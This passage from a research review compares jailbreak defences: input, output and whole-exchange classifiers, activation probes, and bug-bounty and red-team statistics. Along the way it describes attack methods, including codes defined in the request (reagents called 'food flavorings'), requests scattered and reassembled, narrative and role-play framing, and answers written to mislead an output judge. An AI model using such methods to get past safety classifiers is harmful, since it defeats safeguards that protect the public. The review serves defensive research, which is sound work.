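A bounty that finds nothing puts only a loose limit on how hard the system is to break. Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at the rate seen in the public challenge, one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in the bounty's 4,720 hours would then be

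e^(−4,720 / 3,700) ≈ 0.28

The two systems may therefore have been equally hard to break, even though the bounty found no universal jailbreak and the challenge found one. When a search of n hours finds none, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of discovery at 3/n per hour. That limit is one per 1,600 hours for the bounty and one per 330 hours for a 1,000-hour search like the one on Fable 5.

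Hours spent by different testers can't be compared directly either. The bounty's active participants averaged about 26 hours each, and presumably spent many of those hours learning how the system behaved. The government's experts needed six or seven hours to break other systems. They may also have better access than any criminal. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes and the written reasoning of its safety monitors, and turned off some defences so that testers could examine the others separately. The institute's findings are therefore better evidence of whether a weakness exists than of how soon an outsider would find it.

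The prize rules also shape what people look for. Anthropic paid participants once an answer reached half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer, so they had little reason to improve it further. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, since an attack that answers only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Anthropic's focus is defensible for weapons that require many correct steps, but one answer could be enough for a damaging piece of malware. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a list of what it does and does not intend Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block.

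Anthropic also wrote the rules, trained the classifiers, designed the grading and decided which successes were universal. Outside testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it when the developer controls access and publication.

Most of the strong results come from subjects with few innocent uses. The UK AI Security Institute found it much easier to jailbreak systems outside biological misuse, partly because some monitoring models cover only one kind of harm. It also notes that subjects with few innocent uses may be easier to defend without blocking legitimate work. A similar classifier might therefore do worse on medical or cybersecurity requests, where the right decision can depend on who is asking.

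## Comparisons of judges that read the request, the answer or both

Framing can change a judge's verdict only if the judge reads it. An input judge reads everything the user writes, including any role, argument or stated purpose. An output judge reads the generator's answer, which usually repeats little of that. A judge of the whole exchange reads both. Judging only the answer should therefore exclude much of the framing, but it also removes context the judge may need to understand the answer. Attackers learned to exploit this missing context, and Anthropic responded by replacing its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange.

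### One role-play request in three versions

A newspaper's puzzle assistant might be allowed to discuss crosswords but not to reveal today's answers, with a judge that flags any text that reveals one. A user asks the assistant to play a lighthouse keeper telling his niece a bedtime story, and to mention in passing what the keeper wrote at seven across.

A judge that reads only this request sees text about the keeper, the niece and the story, with one phrase about the crossword in the middle. If most story requests in its training data were harmless, nearly all of this text lowers its estimate of harm. It also has to predict whether the generator will comply.

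In the answer, the keeper describes the fog and says that he wrote "lantern". The answer doesn't include the instructions to stay in character, because the generator followed them without repeating them. If the user had also claimed to be the crossword editor, that claim would probably be missing too. But the answer still contains the story, and Eiras and colleagues found that a story can be enough to mislead some trained classifiers.

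The third version keeps the fact that seven across is "lantern" and leaves out the story, so nothing in it could mislead the judge. But another model has to rewrite the answer to produce this version, and that model reads the story.

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that uses the answer to remove the framing of the request. A language model reads the answer and infers a request that could have produced it. If the generator refuses this inferred request, the system refuses the original too. The researchers argue that the inferred request tends to reveal the user's real aim because the attacker does not directly manipulate it. An attacker can still manipulate it indirectly by getting the generator to include particular words in its answer.

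A judge that reads only the output doesn't see the framing of the request, even when that framing is honest evidence about who is asking. The real crossword editor is allowed to see the answer, but the judge treats the editor like everyone else.

Input and output judges may not share a definition of harm. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) label items "sensitive" when annotators reached no clear majority. They count sensitive requests as safe, because the generator can still answer with care, but sensitive answers as harmful.

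### Answers that make sense only beside the request

Now suppose the user tells the puzzle assistant to write "teapot" whenever it means "lantern". The assistant then gives "teapot" as the answer to seven across. To an output judge, this appears to be a wrong answer that doesn't reveal the solution.

Anthropic's red teamers did the same with dangerous content. In an example from *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the generator calls chemical reagents "food flavorings", so its answer looks like harmless advice about food. The request defines this code. Separate input and output classifiers can both miss the harm because neither reads the code's definition together with its use.

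*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of two weaknesses in the 2025 system. The other was reconstruction, in which the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless material and has the generator put them together. The input classifier could miss the pieces, and the attacker could also disguise the answer if necessary.

Such disguises make the generator less capable. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in plain text, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Neither attack used a code explained only in the request, so the loss from that kind of disguise may differ.

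### Replacing two classifiers with one

Anthropic's exchange classifier first assesses the request, then reassesses the exchange as the answer appears. The researchers expected it to catch reconstruction attacks once the generator began to assemble the pieces. They also expected it to catch coded answers, because it could compare them with the request. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

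Red teamers attacked the old and new designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by slightly more than half.

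These counts are too small to show whether the two designs' true rates differ. If the rates were the same, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. The times also favour the exchange classifier, but there are equally few of them. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

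The two designs also differed in more than what the classifier could read. The old design used a smaller model to check answers, whereas the exchange classifier used Claude 3.5 Haiku throughout, which increased the compute required by 50%. Some of the improvement may come from a more capable model reading the answers. Sharma and colleagues had also chosen a less accurate scoring method for the original output classifier because it was simpler to run while an answer streamed. The generators differed too (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4), though the researchers argue that the classifiers matter much more than the generator.

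The new design may be more vulnerable to framing, because the exchange classifier reads the user's role and argument throughout the answer, while the old output classifier never read them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions that developers could keep an output-only classifier as an extra layer, but the researchers tested the exchange classifier alone, so their results do not show whether the extra layer would have caught anything more.

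### The two-stage system

To reduce the cost, Anthropic next put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones on, so its false positives cost computing time but do not cause refusals. It costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. Relative to running the large classifier on everything, the cost is

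1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that. The next step was to make the first stage almost free by using a probe.

At each token, the linear probe multiplies the generator's activations from all layers by learned weights and adds up the results. The researchers average these scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag. By their rough estimate, such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

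Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag those too. The researchers therefore weight the loss at each token in proportion to

exp(average score / τ)

where τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1 and average scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three points, the last point gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can then score the harmless opening as harmless at little cost. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

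In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict on those exchanges depends on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares the four systems, with the cost of the old design set to 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
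| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

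The new architecture accounts for little of the reported drop in refusals. The final system refused 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic over a month, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original system. But Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and the two systems before the final one refused slightly less than it did. The final rate is still far more practical than the 44% refused by the 2025 prototype.

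Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no attack that got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard. By the rule of thumb for searches that find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks is about one per 580 hours. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

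The three exchange-based systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their true rate were the same as the old design's, a result this favourable would occur only about one time in 20. However, Anthropic had also changed the underlying models, half of the questions and the rewards by then, so the combined figure is weak evidence about the effect of placement alone.

### Whether a probe inherits the generator's conflict

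Zhao and colleagues measured a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal. Whether a probe inherits the conflict depends on which one it has learned to detect. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal will also defeat a probe that relies on the refusal signal, but perhaps not one that relies on the harmfulness signal.

Anthropic's training data should push the probe towards the second signal, because they include harmful answers. Those answers contain no refusal, so a probe that only detected refusal would fit the labels badly. This is an inference from the method, since the researchers did not compare the probe's weights with either signal.

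The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had not gone into the training data. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the small classifier and nearly as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained harmful detail, so a probe that flagged only refusals should have done badly.

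However, the test leaves the conflict question partly open. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, but the red teaming described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* involved other Claude models. Sonnet 4 may therefore have been processing another model's answers without having been jailbroken itself. The researchers also did not compare the same request with and without a role or an argument.

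The probe and the classifier agreed less with each other in ranking the red-team exchanges than two external classifiers did, and averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone. This suggests that the two have partly different weaknesses. The external classifiers had similar designs and training, though, so their closer agreement is expected. In its summary, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final output. The paper does not test that claim, and the persuasion and coding disguises discussed earlier did weaken the harm signal in smaller models.

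Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives more direct evidence on framing. Its probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processed requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers also prompted Flash to act as the judge. They had another model rewrite each plain request as a narrative, and checked that the answers were still harmful. The table gives first the percentage of harmful requests that each judge missed, then the percentage of similar but harmless security questions that it flagged.

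| Judge of the request | Plain | Known jailbreaks | Narrative | Harmless questions flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main probe | 8.6 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 6.7 |
| Similar probe, token scores combined differently | 8.1 | 3.6 | 23.0 | 12.8 |
| Basic linear probe | 13.7 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 6.7 |

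Narrative framing increased every judge's miss rate, including the main probe's, which rose by 34 percentage points. Reading activations evidently gives no general protection against this framing. But the main probe missed fewer harmful requests when they came with a known jailbreak. It had not been trained on these jailbreaks, but their wording may still have made the requests look more suspicious.

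Prompted Flash, which keeps all its training to be helpful, missed half as many narratives as the main probe. Part of that gap comes from the choice of cut-off, since Flash also flagged about twice as many of the harmless questions. The second probe was similar to Flash both in the share of harmless questions it flagged and in the share of narratives it missed. So whether one of these judges inherits the generator's objectives is a poor predictor of whether narratives will mislead it.

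Google also combined the main probe with Flash, running Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain, on about 8% of requests. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. It cannot help when a narrative leads the probe to classify a request as harmless with high confidence, because Flash doesn't run on that request.

### Cheap judges of the request

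A year earlier, Anthropic had compared several designs that need little compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained probes, partly retrained copies of the generator and dedicated classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. All the judges read only the request. The harmful test items included about 4,000 disguised questions and 2,500 red-team prompts that had drawn a harmful answer.

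The comparison gave most weight to performance at low false positive rates, between 0.1% and 10%. Retraining only the generator's last layer worked about as well as a dedicated classifier that used 25% as much compute as the generator. The best probes performed better than a dedicated classifier that used about 2% of the generator's compute and worse than one that used about 9%. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. Averaging works badly on long prompts because the harmful part may be only a few words.

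The researchers also prompted the generator's own model to act as a judge, with no further training. They added a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and measured the probability that the model gave to a "harmful" verdict. In the question, they warned that harmful content might appear as fiction or in code words. One of the better probes used the same question but read the model's activations at the end of the question instead of its answer.

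Comparing these two judges could help separate what a model represents from what it outputs. However, the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples and the prompted model was not, so a difference between them would not show that helpfulness had distorted the model's verdict. The researchers did not report results by type of framing or test these judges against direct attacks. They warn that probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

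### Other comparisons of placement

The cleanest test would give one judge the same framed exchanges three times, showing it only the request, only the answer, or both. The closest comparisons each omit part of this design.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave five classifiers either the request alone or the request and the answer. Their data came from seven open-weight models that each answered about 6,000 requests. Only 3.66% of the answers were harmful, although about half of the requests were labeled malicious.

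Each classifier's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a judge catches most harmful items with few wrong flags. Random guessing would score about 0.036. After fine-tuning, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.052 on the request alone and 0.885 with the answer. The other four scored 0.38–0.51 on the request alone and 0.65–0.71 with the answer. With only the first 30% of the answer, scores reached about 85–95% of their full-answer level, so a judge could often stop a harmful answer early.

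These gains are weak evidence about framing. The label depended on what the model wrote, so a classifier that read only the request had to predict which models would comply. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful answer to 509 of the requests, but all seven did so for only 18. The classifiers had also been trained with the answers present, which put them at a disadvantage when they saw only the request. Most of the malicious requests were direct or contained injected commands, and no classifier judged the answer alone. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) also notes that a guard can pass a request and then flag it after reading the answer.

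An older study, *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* by Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), did include judges that read only the answer. The study tested whether classifiers could stop a generator from giving bomb-making instructions. For each type of attack, the researchers lowered the cut-off until the judge caught every successful attack they had found, then measured how many ordinary requests it would block.

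To defend against prompts that a program had repeatedly rewritten, three judges that read only the answer needed to block at most 0.35% of ordinary requests. Two versions of Llama Guard 2, which read both the request and the answer, needed to block about 6%. The rewritten requests may have misled the judges that read them, but the judges also used different underlying models and training, which may explain the gap instead.

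Output judges lost their advantage and did worse when the researchers told the generator to write its answer in a form that would mislead the judge. They then needed to block between 31% and 100% of ordinary requests, so an output judge is still exposed to an attacker who can get the generator to repeat a command. The 100% figure came from GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Another GPT-4o judge, which read the whole exchange, needed to block only 0.12%. Its developers had marked off the text with random strings and made the software reject any verdict in an unexpected format, and these precautions probably explain more of the improvement than the extra context does. This judge still missed one of 321 existing jailbreaks.

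*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) compared two probes on diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of an answer in parallel instead of writing from left to right. One probe read the model's states for the request, and the other read its states for the answer positions while they were still blank. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on LLaDA-8B.

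| Kind of attack | No probe | Request probe | Blank-answer probe | Both, scores combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic rewriting | 100.0 | 1.7 | 30.0 | 0.6 |
| Request nested in a scenario | 100.0 | 23.3 | 39.4 | 14.4 |
| Text mixed with blanks to fill | 97.1 | 63.4 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

Neither probe was better against every attack. Combining them usually helped, but the benefit varied by model. On Dream-7B, requests nested in a scenario got past the request probe 88.9% of the time and the blank-answer probe every time, and they still got past the two combined 87.2% of the time. The blank-answer probe reads states that already depend on the full request and its framing, so it is not an output judge in the usual sense.
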